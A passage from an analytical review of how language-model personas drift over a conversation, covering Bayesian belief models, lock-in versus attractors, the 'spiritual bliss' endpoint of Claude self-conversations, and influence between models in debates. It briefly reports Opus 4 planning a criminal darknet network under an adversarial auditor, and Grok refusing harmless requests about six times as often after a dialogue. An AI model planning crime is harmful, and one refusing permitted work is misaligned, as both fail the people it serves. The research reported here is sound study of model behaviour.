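To test the formula, Bigelow and colleagues fitted its four constants to results from nine tenths of the steering strengths and predicted the results for the rest. For Llama 3.1 8B, predicted and measured probabilities correlated at 0.98, and predicted and measured switching points at 0.97. The correlation for switching points was 0.91 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.97 for Gemma 2 9B. Llama 3.1 70B followed the same formula but switched after only a few examples.

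The formula predicted unseen conditions well, but those conditions were fairly similar to the ones used for fitting. The held-out steering strengths generally had neighbours in the fitting data, so simply interpolating between those neighbours would be a hard baseline to beat. Forecasting a real conversation would be harder, because the formula's constants would have to be estimated from the opening turns or from other personas. The formula also doesn't hold under very strong steering, where the answers approached 50-50 however many examples the prompt contained.

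Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to averages over 100 random sequences of examples. A smooth average curve could come from beliefs that rise gradually in every sequence, or from abrupt switches that happen at different points in different sequences. The formula predicts the average either way, but it would forecast individual conversations well only in the first case.

### Traces of a belief

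In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) looked for the belief inside Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model statements by one of three personas and expressed its hidden state as a weighted mixture of three persona vectors. The correct persona's weight rose from one third with no statements to 0.95 after 128. In small networks that they trained on artificial data, such weights closely tracked the exact Bayesian probabilities. No exact probabilities exist for the personas, so the match there is only qualitative.

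In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B answer a question about the night sky as a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant, then measured the probability of every token in these answers under a generic prompt for a helpful assistant. Over the first 20 tokens, the text was two to three times as surprising under the generic prompt as under the original one, but by token 80 the gap had narrowed considerably. If this reflects a shift in which persona the model infers, much of that shift happens within a single reply. However, the gap would also narrow if the model merely picked up the vocabulary of the text.

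Another of G.'s experiments contradicts the simplest version of the account. When asked whether it had written a text, the model playing a pirate gave "Me" a probability of 0.97 for a dragon's texts, but the model playing a dragon gave only 0.30 for a pirate's. For distinctive characters, comparing how well the two personas predict the text did not explain such judgments, and comparing the persona being played with the Assistant worked better. G. speculates that the model can only compare a persona with the Assistant, in which case $c'$ would be the Assistant rather than every other possible speaker.

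Two hypotheses may also be too few. *Stories in Space* (2026) found that steering a model toward sadness also changed its belief in anger, so evidence for one trait can shift belief in others.

### Equal beliefs that respond differently

If the log-odds are a complete state, a model should respond the same way to the same message in any two conversations with the same log-odds. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar requirement with coin flips in *Same Answer, Different Future*. Models saw 64 flips, either written out one by one or summarised as a count of heads and tails. The two versions are equivalent for an ideal observer. The researchers picked cases in which a model's estimates for the next flip agreed to within 0.02 between the two versions, then added the same 16 new flips to each.

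In four of the six models in this test, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the summary as after the full record. In a fifth, it moved 2.5 times as far after the full record as after the summary. Across nine models, the 64 flips carried as much weight as 20 to 53 new flips when written out, and as much as 9 to 151 new flips when summarised. When three of the models reasoned first and wrote down the counts, the weight returned to between 58 and 67 new flips.

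Although the result is about coins rather than personas, it suggests a risk for long chats. An application that replaces earlier turns with a summary might leave the persona unchanged but alter how easily the next message dislodges it.

They also steered the activations only once, while the model read the earlier flips, whereas Bigelow and colleagues' formula assumes continuous steering. In two 8-billion-parameter models, 16 new flips largely undid the change, but a neutral passage of the same length did not. Qwen 3.8 27B kept the change about as well as it kept ordinary evidence. Li, Wu and colleagues propose that these models keep no running total and instead re-estimate the belief from the text each time. If so, the information that sustains a persona is mostly in the transcript.

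### When the model writes the evidence

In the experiments with questionnaires and coins, other people or a program wrote the evidence, but in a chat, the model writes about half of the transcript itself. If the model were an ideal Bayesian predictor that sampled its replies from its own predictions, a slightly piratical reply would not, on average, lead to increasingly piratical ones.

Suppose the predictor gives a 10% probability to being a pirate and 90% to being the Assistant. A pirate uses a nautical word in 80% of replies and the Assistant in 20%. The predictor therefore produces a nautical reply with probability $0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.26$. After such a reply, the probability of the pirate is $0.08/0.26$, or 31%. After a plain reply, it is $0.02/0.74$, or 2.7%. The average is

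$$0.26 \times \frac{0.08}{0.26} + 0.74 \times \frac{0.02}{0.74} = 0.10,$$

exactly where it started. The probability of each reply cancels, as it did in the proof that iterated learning preserves the prior. This is the martingale property: the expected value of the next belief equals the present belief.

Within each conversation, the predictor still becomes more certain of one character, because every reply carries some information about the speaker. This effect, called lock-in, eventually leaves 10% of conversations with the pirate and 90% with the Assistant, and chance in the early replies largely decides which. A persona that starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 would take over about one conversation in a thousand this way. The steady doubling in the earlier example requires outside evidence, such as a user's messages.

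### An urn that remembers

A Pólya urn behaves the same way. It starts with one red and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. The chance that the next ball is red is then 2/3 after a red draw and 1/3 after a blue draw. Averaged over the two equally likely first draws, it is still 1/2. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) notes that a Bayesian observer with a Beta prior predicts by the same rule, with the starting balls as the prior and the drawn balls as the evidence.

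The share of red balls settles in every run, but at a different value each time, and all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. The first ten draws account for 83% of the variance in the final share. Later draws matter less because the urn already contains many balls.

The starting amounts determine how strong the lock-in is. If the urn starts with a twentieth of a ball of each colour and every draw adds a whole ball, a red first draw raises the chance of red to 95%. A first reply in a very distinctive voice should have a similar effect and nearly settle the character. If the urn starts with 50 balls of each colour, a few early draws would barely change the odds.

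### Do language models have the martingale property?

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) ran an early test, on models that are now old, in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* They gave models including Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a series of 50 coin flips to continue. Over 25 further flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 flips, models left that range more often. The models also failed tests with normally distributed numbers and with short descriptions of patients.

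Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. They also pointed out that small errors build up. A model with a 1% chance of making an error at each step has a 63% chance of making at least one in 100 steps. Their results from long runs therefore rule out an ideal predictor, but a model could still be nearly ideal from one turn to the next.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in its context. In their example, the average probabilities of the options shifted over about the first five answers and then levelled off. Starting the list of earlier answers with five from separate runs removed most of the shift, and fine-tuning the model to make its early and late predictions agree reduced it further.

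A stable average is necessary for the martingale property but does not prove it, because a process with an attractor also has a stable average once it settles. The stable answers were also no more accurate than direct ones. On a test of common sense, the most frequent answer in the repeated series was right for 50% of questions, compared with 78% when the question was asked directly. The instruction to answer repeatedly may account for some of this gap. With five starting answers, the series also reached 78%.

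*Martingale Score* (2025) tests the property by regressing the change in belief on the prior belief. The slope should be zero. A positive slope means that a model already leaning one way tends to lean further, which the paper calls belief entrenchment. Dongre and colleagues used nearly the same regression to look for a restoring force. Noise makes the slope negative, so it can look like a restoring force but cannot explain entrenchment.

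### Telling lock-in from attraction

In a system with a single attractor, behavior eventually stops depending on the starting point, whereas under lock-in, chance differences from early in the conversation persist. Comparing two sets of runs can distinguish these cases, provided that the user's messages are the same in every run.

| | One attractor | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| Many runs from the same opening | Each run keeps fluctuating around a shared level | Each run settles near a level of its own |
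| Runs from different openings | The averages converge | The averages stay apart |

Runs from the same opening spread out in both the linear model and the urn, so the size of the spread is not enough to tell them apart. The experimenter has to check whether runs that are high early are also high later. In the linear model with a carry-over of 0.8, the scores at turns 10 and 30 correlate at about 0.01 once the process has settled. In the urn that starts with one ball of each colour, the shares after 10 and 30 draws correlate at 0.94.

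If two conversations open differently, with starting values of 0.8 and 0.2, the linear model shrinks the gap between them from 0.6 to 0.06 in ten turns. If two urns start with those shares of red, the gap stays at 0.6 on average, however long they run.

A slow attractor can look like lock-in, because with a carry-over of 0.99 per turn, 82% of a gap remains after 20 turns. Two attractors with separate basins also preserve a difference between openings. An ideal predictor, however, should show a more specific pattern, in which a persona given a 30% probability by the opening emerges in 30% of the runs from that opening.

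Transmission chains have produced both attraction, when Llama 3 8B corrected its own answers, and lock-in, when GPT-4o-mini predicted coin flips. In chats, a behaviour that persists from turn to turn, as Simhi and colleagues found for refusals, is consistent with either pattern.

### Sources of drift in one direction

If personas drift in the same direction in most conversations, something must break the martingale property. The simplest cause is the other speaker's messages, because the property holds only if the predictor assigns them the right probabilities. A user who keeps asking the Assistant about its feelings can push the predictor's belief about the persona steadily in one direction, even if the predictor is otherwise ideal.

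The decoding method is another possible cause of drift. In the pirate example, a plain reply has a probability of 74%, so greedy decoding always produces one. The probability of the pirate then falls from 10% to 2.7% after one turn and 0.7% after two, and the persona vanishes from every conversation instead of surviving in a tenth of them. Low temperatures have a similar effect.

*When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) measured a related effect in models that repeat a sentence. The log-odds of repeating it climbed steeply over the first few repetitions and reached 6 to 18, depending on the model, after 200. Truncated sampling, which discards improbable tokens, could make the loop inescapable by removing every token that would break it, while ordinary sampling always left some chance of escape. Even when escape was possible, it was sometimes so unlikely that the loop lasted to the end of a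 3,000-token text.

A model may also give its own replies the wrong weight. If a nautical reply doubles the odds of the pirate when it should quadruple them, and a plain reply halves them when it should quarter them, the pirate's average probability falls from 10% to 8.6% in one turn. On average, too little weight weakens a persona that starts below even odds and strengthens one that starts above them, which is the entrenchment that the Martingale Score detects. The discount in Bigelow and colleagues' formula could have this effect if it also applies to the model's own replies. Too much weight moves the average the other way. Counting each reply twice raises it from 10% to 17%, although single conversations lock in sooner. Urn models are similarly sensitive to the strength of reinforcement. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* describes a model of online recommendations in which reinforcement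 that grows more slowly than the share of clicks balances two items, while reinforcement that grows faster eventually leaves only one.

Because a chat keeps its earlier turns in the input, a strong prior for the Assistant cannot by itself make an assigned persona fade. The prior exerts a repeated pull only if the earlier evidence loses weight. Li, Wu and colleagues found partial signs of this. When Llama 3.1 8B predicted the next coin flip, a written record of 64 flips counted only as much as 17 should, and records longer than 32 added little. If the evidence for a persona has a similar ceiling, later turns would displace earlier ones, and the model would show attraction instead of the lock-in expected of an ideal predictor.

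## Where copies of one model end up when they talk to each other

In self-interaction, no user brings the conversation back to a task. The "spiritual bliss" state, the best-known result, comes from the system card that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. (A system card is a developer's report on the abilities, behaviour and risks of a new model.)

### Claude Opus 4 talking to itself

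Anthropic connected two instances of Opus 4 and gave them minimal instructions, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of conversations, the instances soon began discussing consciousness, self-awareness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and moved on to spiritual and poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had reached cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or nearly empty messages that stood for silence. In one example, the instances began by comparing their experiences as AI models and ended by exchanging "Namaste" and stage directions such as "Perfect stillness".

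Anthropic counted the words and emoji in 200 of these conversations, each 30 turns long.

| Word or emoji | Average uses per conversation | Conversations containing it | Most uses in one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "consciousness" | 95.7 | 100% | 553 |
| "dance" | 60.0 | 99% | 531 |
| "eternal" | 53.8 | 99.5% | 342 |
| "love" | 52.8 | 95% | 411 |
| Circling star | 29.5 | 65.5% | 511 |
| Folded hands | 13.1 | 42.5% | 136 |
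| Spiral | 15.0 | 16.5% | 2,725 |

One conversation contained 2,725 of the 3,000 spirals (an average of 15.0 across 200 conversations).

The counts cover whole conversations, so they are better evidence that the conversations share a vocabulary than that they end the same way. A conversation that never got past philosophy would still contain the word "consciousness" many times. Anthropic says only that "most" of the conversations reached the shared ending.

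### A way out after seven turns

Anthropic also let the instances end the conversation at any time, and they did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and exchanged thanks, but the conversations had typically not reached the spiritual language, the emoji or the silence.

The exchange of thanks looks like a natural place to stop, but the usual experiment makes both instances keep replying for another 20 turns or more. The bliss state is therefore an endpoint of conversations that have to continue, and some of what the instances write in those extra turns may be an extended goodbye.

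The early exits are also evidence against the idea that the instances steer toward the state because they prefer it. When Anthropic showed Opus 4 the transcripts, the model described such conversations as positive and joyous, if it had any experience at all. But when it could end the conversation, it usually did so before reaching that state. A model may describe a state favourably after reading about it without tending to seek it out.

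### Conversations that began with a task

Opus 4 also entered the bliss state within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions in Anthropic's automated alignment tests, even though it had a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. In one test, where an automated auditor was trying to elicit dangerous behaviour, Opus 4 began by planning a criminal network on the darknet and ended with verses about a gateless gate and a pathless path. Anthropic had seen no other comparable state.

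These tests are better evidence for an attractor than the open-ended conversations, which all began with an invitation to talk freely. But 87% of the tests had not reached the state after 50 turns. If the chance of entering it were constant, it would be about 0.28% per turn, and half of all conversations would enter it within about 250 turns. The chance may not be constant, though, and many of these conversations might never have reached the state. The auditor may also have contributed to the cases that did, especially if it was a Claude model, as in another of Anthropic's tests.

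Such conversations were rare with human users. Anthropic screened 250,000 transcripts from early testing of an intermediate version of Opus 4 and found 1,787 in which the model expressed extreme happiness. Philosophical exploration of consciousness accounted for 3.87% of those, or about 69 conversations, one in 3,600 of all the transcripts. The screening would have missed calmer conversations on the same subject, but the model evidently doesn't reach this state most of the time in ordinary use.

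### Later versions end up elsewhere

In 2026, Anthropic compared several generations of Claude for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview. Each model had 200 conversations with itself, which lasted 30 turns and began with some variant of "You may act freely in this open-ended context".

| Model | Most common topic | Reported ending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Spiritual bliss (32%) |
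| Claude Opus 4.6 | Whether the exchange is a performance (46%) | Exchange of single emoji (57%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty about its own experience (50%) | Circular talk about being unable to finish (55%) |

Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5% of those of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The conversation itself was the main topic in 50% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. The bliss ending disappeared from the 4.5 generation onward. With 200 conversations per model, chance would typically shift these percentages by only three or four points, which is too little to explain the differences between versions.

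The changes do not follow a steady trend, and predicting that each model would end up where its predecessor did would have been badly wrong several times. Opus 4.1 used an average of 1,306 emoji per conversation, and Opus 4.5 used 0.2. In Opus 4.6, the next version, most conversations shrank to only emoji. Mythos Preview averaged 37 emoji per conversation.

However, consciousness, performance, uncertainty about experience and the conversation itself all concern the speakers or their exchange. Anthropic reports that some instances began by inventing a small task to pursue together but drifted away from it within a few turns. In one conversation, two instances of Mythos Preview wrote a sonnet about looking for a foundation and never finding one. They then agreed that the next symbol would be the last word, but kept exchanging emoji and goodbyes.

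The large apparent drop from "most" for Opus 4 to 32% for Opus 4.1 may reflect a difference in what the two experiments counted. The later comparison defined the bliss ending as long runs of affirmations in capitals, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji. A conversation that closed with quiet talk of cosmic unity might have counted in the first experiment but not in the second.

Anthropic has not made this comparison a regular part of its system cards. No section on self-interaction appears in the tables of contents of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, or its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

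### Models from other companies

Other models besides Claude also reach this state. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) ran 60-message conversations between two instances of the same model, with 30 messages from each. The prompt told each instance that it was an AI agent talking to another AI agent, with complete freedom to explore whatever "calls to you". Every conversation in the main experiment opened with "Hello!".

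Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as the judge, labeled each dialogue with a moving window of 14 messages, assigning every window to one of six phases. Lopez-Sola and colleagues took the phases from an earlier project on the bliss state and counted the last two, "spiritual/meditative convergence" and "symbolic compression", as spiritual bliss.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B all reached these phases in the first half of the dialogue and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly remained in earlier phases. The main comparison excluded Haiku and included five dialogues for each of the other six models. Of those 30 dialogues, 21 reached the state.

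The result for Sonnet 4.5 conflicts with Anthropic's finding that the bliss ending disappeared with the 4.5 generation. Different definitions probably explain part of the conflict. The judge had to assign every dialogue to one of six phases, and could easily have labeled an exchange of single emoji, which Anthropic treats as a separate ending, as "symbolic compression". The prompts also differed. Telling a model that it is an AI talking to another AI, and inviting it to follow what calls to it, suggests introspection more strongly than telling it to act freely. Conversation length cannot explain the conflict, because Sonnet 4.5 reached the bliss ending within the first 30 messages.

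Lopez-Sola and colleagues also traced the dialogues in embedding space, using the method of Ko and Geiping, who had found that each model's debates ended in a separate region. The dialogues that reached bliss occupied a distinct region. The researchers conclude that models get there from different starting points, and that the attractor therefore reflects the dynamics of dialogue rather than a particular model or prompt.

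Their data support a narrower conclusion. The starting points differ mainly because different models answer the same greeting differently, so the experiment provides little evidence about how wide the basin is for any one model. The outcome also depended heavily on the model, since most of the nine dialogues that stayed out of the state came from Grok and GPT-4.1 nano. A stronger test would start one model from many unrelated conversations, as Anthropic's alignment tests did by accident.

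### Harmful requests after a dialogue

The endpoint matters in practice if it changes how a model handles the next request. To test this, Lopez-Sola and colleagues put a finished dialogue into the model's context, with the model's own messages as the assistant's and its partner's as the user's. They then sent the model each of 300 requests for hazardous scientific information and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether the answers were safe.

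Without a dialogue, Claude Sonnet 4.5 already gave safe answers more than 90% of the time, while the five models from other companies did so 36% to 72% of the time. A dialogue raised the rate of safe answers for all five, greatly for Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek, less for Grok and marginally for GPT-4.1 nano.

A model could become safer in this sense just by refusing everything, so the team also sent 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. Gemini and DeepSeek refused no more of these than before, but Grok refused about six times as many, whether or not its dialogue had reached the bliss state.

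Safe answers increased most after dialogues that ended in bliss. This is weak evidence that bliss itself makes models safer, because those dialogues came mostly from Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek, while the others came mainly from Grok and GPT-4.1 nano. The difference between endings could therefore largely reflect differences between models. With DeepSeek, a dialogue about arithmetic also made harmful requests less successful, which suggests that a long, calm conversation on any subject may have a similar effect. Lopez-Sola and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

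An experimenter could separate the effects by giving the same model several finished dialogues of equal length, only some of which end in bliss.

The dialogues also led the models to rate the world as safer, better and more alive on questionnaires, and to choose mechanistic explanations less often. The prompt alone had a smaller effect. The end state of a conversation thus affects answers on other subjects, at least while the transcript remains in the context.

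### Amplifying a small bias

To explain why conversations between copies of a model end up where they do, Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares them to repeatedly copying a picture. People asked ChatGPT to reproduce an image hundreds of times, each time from the latest copy, and everyone in it eventually became a grotesque caricature of a Black person. Alexander suggests that the model had a slight bias toward showing diversity, which was almost invisible in one picture but accumulated over many.

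Claude might have a slight bias toward talking about consciousness and bliss. The bias wouldn't show in its answer to a question about flatworm genetics, but if two instances had nothing else to discuss, their conversation would become a little more spiritual with each turn.

The linear model from the first section shows when this works. Here the state is how spiritual a reply is, from 0 to 1, and the intercept $b$ is the bias, a push in the same direction at every turn. With a carry-over of $s$, the conversation settles at $b/(1-s)$. The results below are for a conversation that starts at 0 with a push of 0.05 per turn.

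| Carry-over | After 7 turns | After 30 turns | Attractor location |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 1.00 | End of the scale |

The same push leads to a final deviation of 0.5 when the carry-over is 0.9, but only 0.1 when the carry-over is 0.5. A small bias therefore explains an extreme endpoint only if most of each turn's deviation carries over to the next. Two models that look equally spiritual in single replies could end up far apart if their carry-over differs.

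A model also has many slight biases at once, and the largest may not have the most effect in the long run. Suppose a model has a push of 0.10 toward writing lists, with a carry-over of 0.5, and a push of 0.02 toward spirituality, with a carry-over of 0.95. The lists are five times as noticeable in a single reply, but over many replies the list score settles at 0.2 and the spirituality score at 0.4.

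If conversations reach this state because the model amplifies a bias, that bias should be detectable in a large enough sample of single replies. A model version whose conversations end in a different state should differ in its bias or in how much of that bias carries over from one message to the next. A task should also hold the model back from the state, because each message about the task pushes the other way. The state is rare in ordinary use, which fits this prediction.

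The account fits the start of the conversations less well. Alexander describes a bias that accumulates over hundreds of interactions, but Opus 4 reached the state within 30 turns, and its instances often brought up consciousness in the first message. With this kind of prompt, the bias toward discussing consciousness is large from the beginning and needs no amplification. Amplification is needed at most to explain the later move from philosophy to thanks, chanting and silence.

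### The character behind the bias

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander attributes the amplified bias to the way language models simulate characters, so that training for one trait brings along others that usually accompany it. Anthropic presumably trained Claude to be friendly, compassionate, open-minded and curious, and the result was a character Alexander calls "kind of a hippie". He explains other tendencies the same way, including Claude's concern for animals and its answer, when pressed about gender, that it feels more female than male.

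If this is right, the endpoint should move when a developer changes the character, and it did move between versions of Claude. However, any explanation in which training matters predicts this. The explanation also predicts, more specifically, that models with similar characters should share an endpoint. Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen reached the bliss state although other companies trained them, while Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. The models may still have similar characters, since they share training material and some may have learned from the output of others, but someone would have to measure their characters independently to show it.

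The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different account, in which developers define the assistant character mainly by how it helps users and leave much of the rest unspecified. Without a user, the model has to infer from the text who is speaking and what such a speaker would want to discuss. In this account, two AIs with unspecified characters and complete freedom would naturally begin by discussing what they are.

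This explains why the topics changed across successive Claude versions but remained about the speakers. It also predicts that a detailed character or a definite task should keep the instances away from the state. Most of Anthropic's alignment tests fit that prediction, but the 13% in which Opus 4 abandoned its task do not. It explains less well why self-examination should turn into bliss rather than, say, anxiety. In steering experiments by Lu and colleagues, models pushed far from the Assistant sometimes wrote mystical prose, so this style may be common once the assistant role weakens.

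A model can move from self-examination to claims of experience without a partner. When *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) prompted single models to keep attending to their own processing, the models produced structured first-person reports of experience. Descriptions of this condition were more alike across model families than descriptions of any control condition. The paper likens the result to the bliss state, although reporting experience is still different from writing Sanskrit and sending empty messages. If self-reference is the main cause, two instances that begin by discussing bridge design should reach the bliss state much less often, even if they are equally free to change the subject.

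### Shorter and more predictable replies

None of these accounts explains why so many conversations shrink to emoji or repeated farewells. A possible reason is falling entropy. Entropy measures how uncertain the next word or reply is:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of option $i$. If four replies are equally likely, the entropy is 1.39. If one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, it is only 0.17. A conversation that has begun to repeat itself may become harder and harder to leave, like the repetition loops of the previous section.

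Falling entropy predicts the form of an ending but not its content, so it is compatible with spirals for Opus 4, single emoji for Opus 4.6 and circular goodbyes for Mythos Preview. To test this explanation, researchers could measure the entropy of each reply and check whether it falls before the text visibly starts repeating. They could also insert an unexpected message late in the conversation. If repetition alone keeps the conversation on its theme, one new subject should be enough to change it, whereas a persistent bias would bring the old theme back after some turns.

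Another of Anthropic's experiments suggests that this shrinking does not depend on a second copy of the model. A user repeatedly sent Mythos Preview the message "hi". The model remarked on the pattern for about seven turns, then began a story, a newsletter or a series of fun facts, which it made more elaborate over 50 to 100 turns. In one conversation, eleven animals from "Hi-topia" fought a villain called Lord Bye-ron. Eventually, the replies shrank to one or two emoji or to "hi".

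The user's messages never changed, so no partner was amplifying the model's behavior. The model's own growing transcript, or the lack of anything new to respond to, was enough to produce the very short replies at the end. But the replies became more elaborate before they became shorter, so the long, inventive middle part does not fit a simple account in which repetition reinforces itself from the start.

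The early exits of Opus 4 suggest a related cause. When the instances have nothing left to discuss, they say goodbye and then keep answering each other's goodbyes because neither can end the conversation. Mythos Preview's instances discuss this problem in 55% of their conversations. If so, an option to stop should also keep later versions from reaching their usual endpoints. Testing this would show how much of each endpoint comes from the model and how much from the rule that forces it to continue.

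### Forecasting an endpoint from single replies

Anthropic, Lopez-Sola and colleagues, and Alexander all describe or explain endpoints that were already known. None of them measured a model's single replies and used them to predict where its conversations with itself would end up. Such a prediction would be the most convincing test of a dynamical model, because every quantity in the linear rule concerns only one step.

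The system card for Opus 4 reports one test that could have been used to forecast what the copies would talk about. Anthropic repeatedly offered the model two tasks and asked it to complete the one it preferred. Opus 4 avoided harmful tasks and liked tasks that left it a free choice, but it showed no consistent preference for any subject, so the results gave no reason to predict consciousness. The categories were broad, such as science and humanities, and could have missed a narrower interest. The highest-rated tasks included a short poem about a complex philosophical concept, which seems relevant in hindsight, but also a time traveller's monologue, which has no obvious link to consciousness.

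Opening messages are more informative about a conversation's topic than about its ending. Mythos Preview most often begins by expressing curiosity about its own experience and asking the other instance for an unrehearsed answer, and uncertainty about experience is also its most common topic. But nothing in the first message indicates that the conversation will end in a long struggle to say goodbye, so the topic and the ending may need separate forecasts.

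For a proper forecast, the experimenter could write the conversation histories. Suppose a judge scores spirituality from 0 to 1, and the model continues many histories at each of several levels. If its replies average 0.05 after histories at 0, 0.50 after histories at 0.5 and 0.95 after histories at 1, the carry-over is 0.9, the push is 0.05 and the predicted location is 0.5. The experimenter would record this prediction before running any self-interactions, then compare it with a simple baseline, such as the previous model version's endpoint.

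The measurements could also reveal a curved rule, which a straight line would miss.

| Level of the history | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average next reply | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

Here, replies after a history at 0.25 are less spiritual than the history, and replies after a history at 0.75 are more spiritual than it. Joining the points with straight lines gives attractors near 0.04 and 0.92, with an unstable fixed point at 0.5 between their basins. A conversation about a task would normally stay near the lower attractor and occasionally cross to the upper one by chance, while a prompt that invites introspection might start the conversation above 0.5. The same rule could therefore produce both the 13% in Anthropic's alignment tests and the much higher frequency in open-ended conversations.

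Such a forecast requires many replies. At a carry-over of 0.9, an error of 0.01 in the push moves the predicted location by 0.1. If single replies vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, measuring the push that precisely takes about 400 replies, even when the carry-over is known.

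## How different models pull each other in conversation

In self-interaction, both speakers push the conversation in the same direction. Two different models may push in different directions, and the linear rule from the first section predicts where they will settle. Suppose each model's reply depends on the other's latest message. Model A has a carry-over of 0.9 and a push of 0.02, so it settles at 0.2 when talking to a copy of itself. Model B has a carry-over of 0.5 and a push of 0.4, so it settles at 0.8 with its own copy. When A and B talk to each other, A's replies settle at 0.69 and B's at 0.75. A moves 82% of the way to B's usual endpoint, while B moves only 9% of the way to A's.

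In general, if $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two carry-overs, A moves a fraction

$$\frac{s_A(1-s_B)}{1-s_A s_B}$$

of the distance, so the model with the smaller carry-over gives way less. One carry-over per model, measured in self-interaction, would then predict how far each model moves in every pairing. Ko and Geiping did not fit such a rule, but they measured the movements that it would have to predict.

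### Debates between seven models

The debates lasted 20 turns and covered 20 topics, including zoos, the death penalty and the four-day working week. One speaker's system prompt gave reasons for a proposal, and the other's gave reasons against it. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini Flash, Grok 4.1, Qwen 3.5 and Nemotron debated both themselves and other models, though not in every pairing. Claude Opus 4.5 debated only itself, for ten turns instead of 20.

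Ko and Geiping turned each reply into an embedding of 384 numbers and subtracted the average embedding of all replies on the same topic. The result reflects how a model argues more than what the debate is about. A model's endpoint is the embedding of its final reply.

To measure how distinct a model's end region is, they compared it with the nearest region of another model:

$$S(A) = \frac{\min_B d^2(A,B)}{W(A)}.$$

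Here $W(A)$ is the average squared distance of A's endpoints from their centre, and $d^2(A,B)$ is the average squared distance between an endpoint of A and one of B. Scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping take any score above 1 as a sign that a region is separate from its neighbours.

But no score can be below 1, because the average squared distance between two sets of points is the sum of both spreads and the squared distance between their centres. Two identical regions would score 2. The distance between the centres is better evidence. The squared distance between Nemotron's centre and Gemini's is about 0.12, and chance differences between 20 topics would produce only about 0.02. The two models therefore tend to end in different places, but Nemotron's own endpoints have a spread of 0.37, so its region is broad compared with the gap.

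The regions also appeared when both speakers had the neutral role of discussant, so the opposing roles did not create them. Selected self-interactions ended in similar regions when repeated with three random seeds, and a different embedding model gave similar results. None of these checks started one model from widely different conversations, because every debate on a topic began with the same opening message.

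The debates had probably not settled either. Between the first turn and the last, the spread across topics shrank for Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini and Qwen but grew for the other five models. The replies were still moving away from the original subject at turn 20.

### Four measures of influence

For each topic, let $u_A$ and $u_B$ be the two models' endpoints in self-interaction, and $m_A$ and $m_B$ their endpoints when they debate each other. Pair contraction measures how much closer together they end up:

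$$C = 1 - \frac{|m_A - m_B|}{|u_A - u_B|}.$$

Partnerward pull measures how far A moves along the straight line from its own self-interaction endpoint to its partner's:

$$\alpha_A = \frac{(m_A - u_A)\cdot(u_B - u_A)}{|u_B - u_A|^2}.$$

A pull of 0 means no movement along the line, and a pull of 1 means that A has moved the whole way. The dominance of A over B is $\alpha_B - \alpha_A$, which is positive if B gives way more than A does. Off-axis drift is the movement that the line leaves out:

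$$\delta_A = \frac{|m_A - u_A - \alpha_A(u_B - u_A)|}{|u_B - u_A|}.$$

For example, suppose model A ends at (0, 0) when it talks to itself, and model B ends at (10, 0). When they talk to each other, A ends at (3, 4) and B at (8, 2). A has a pull of 0.3 and an off-axis drift of 0.4, and B has 0.2 for both, so B dominates A by 0.1. The distance between their endpoints falls from 10 to 5.4, a contraction of 46%.

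### How well the endpoints predict mixed debates

On average, two different models ended 23.6% closer together when talking to each other than in self-interaction. This average covers 17 listed pairs, with Grok and Qwen listed twice. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano converged the most, at 68%. Grok and Gemini Flash ended 1.3% farther apart, though this difference could easily be chance.

| Model | Pull | Off-axis drift | Share of squared movement along the line |
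|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 0.266 | 0.734 | 12% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.357 | 0.773 | 18% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.442 | 0.773 | 25% |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.517 | 0.888 | 25% |
| Gemini Flash | 0.540 | 0.869 | 28% |
| Nemotron | 0.588 | 0.871 | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.665 | 0.788 | 42% |

The last column is an estimate, $\alpha^2/(\alpha^2+\delta^2)$, calculated from the averages in the other two. The figure for GPT-4.1 nano comes from a single partner, GPT-4o mini.

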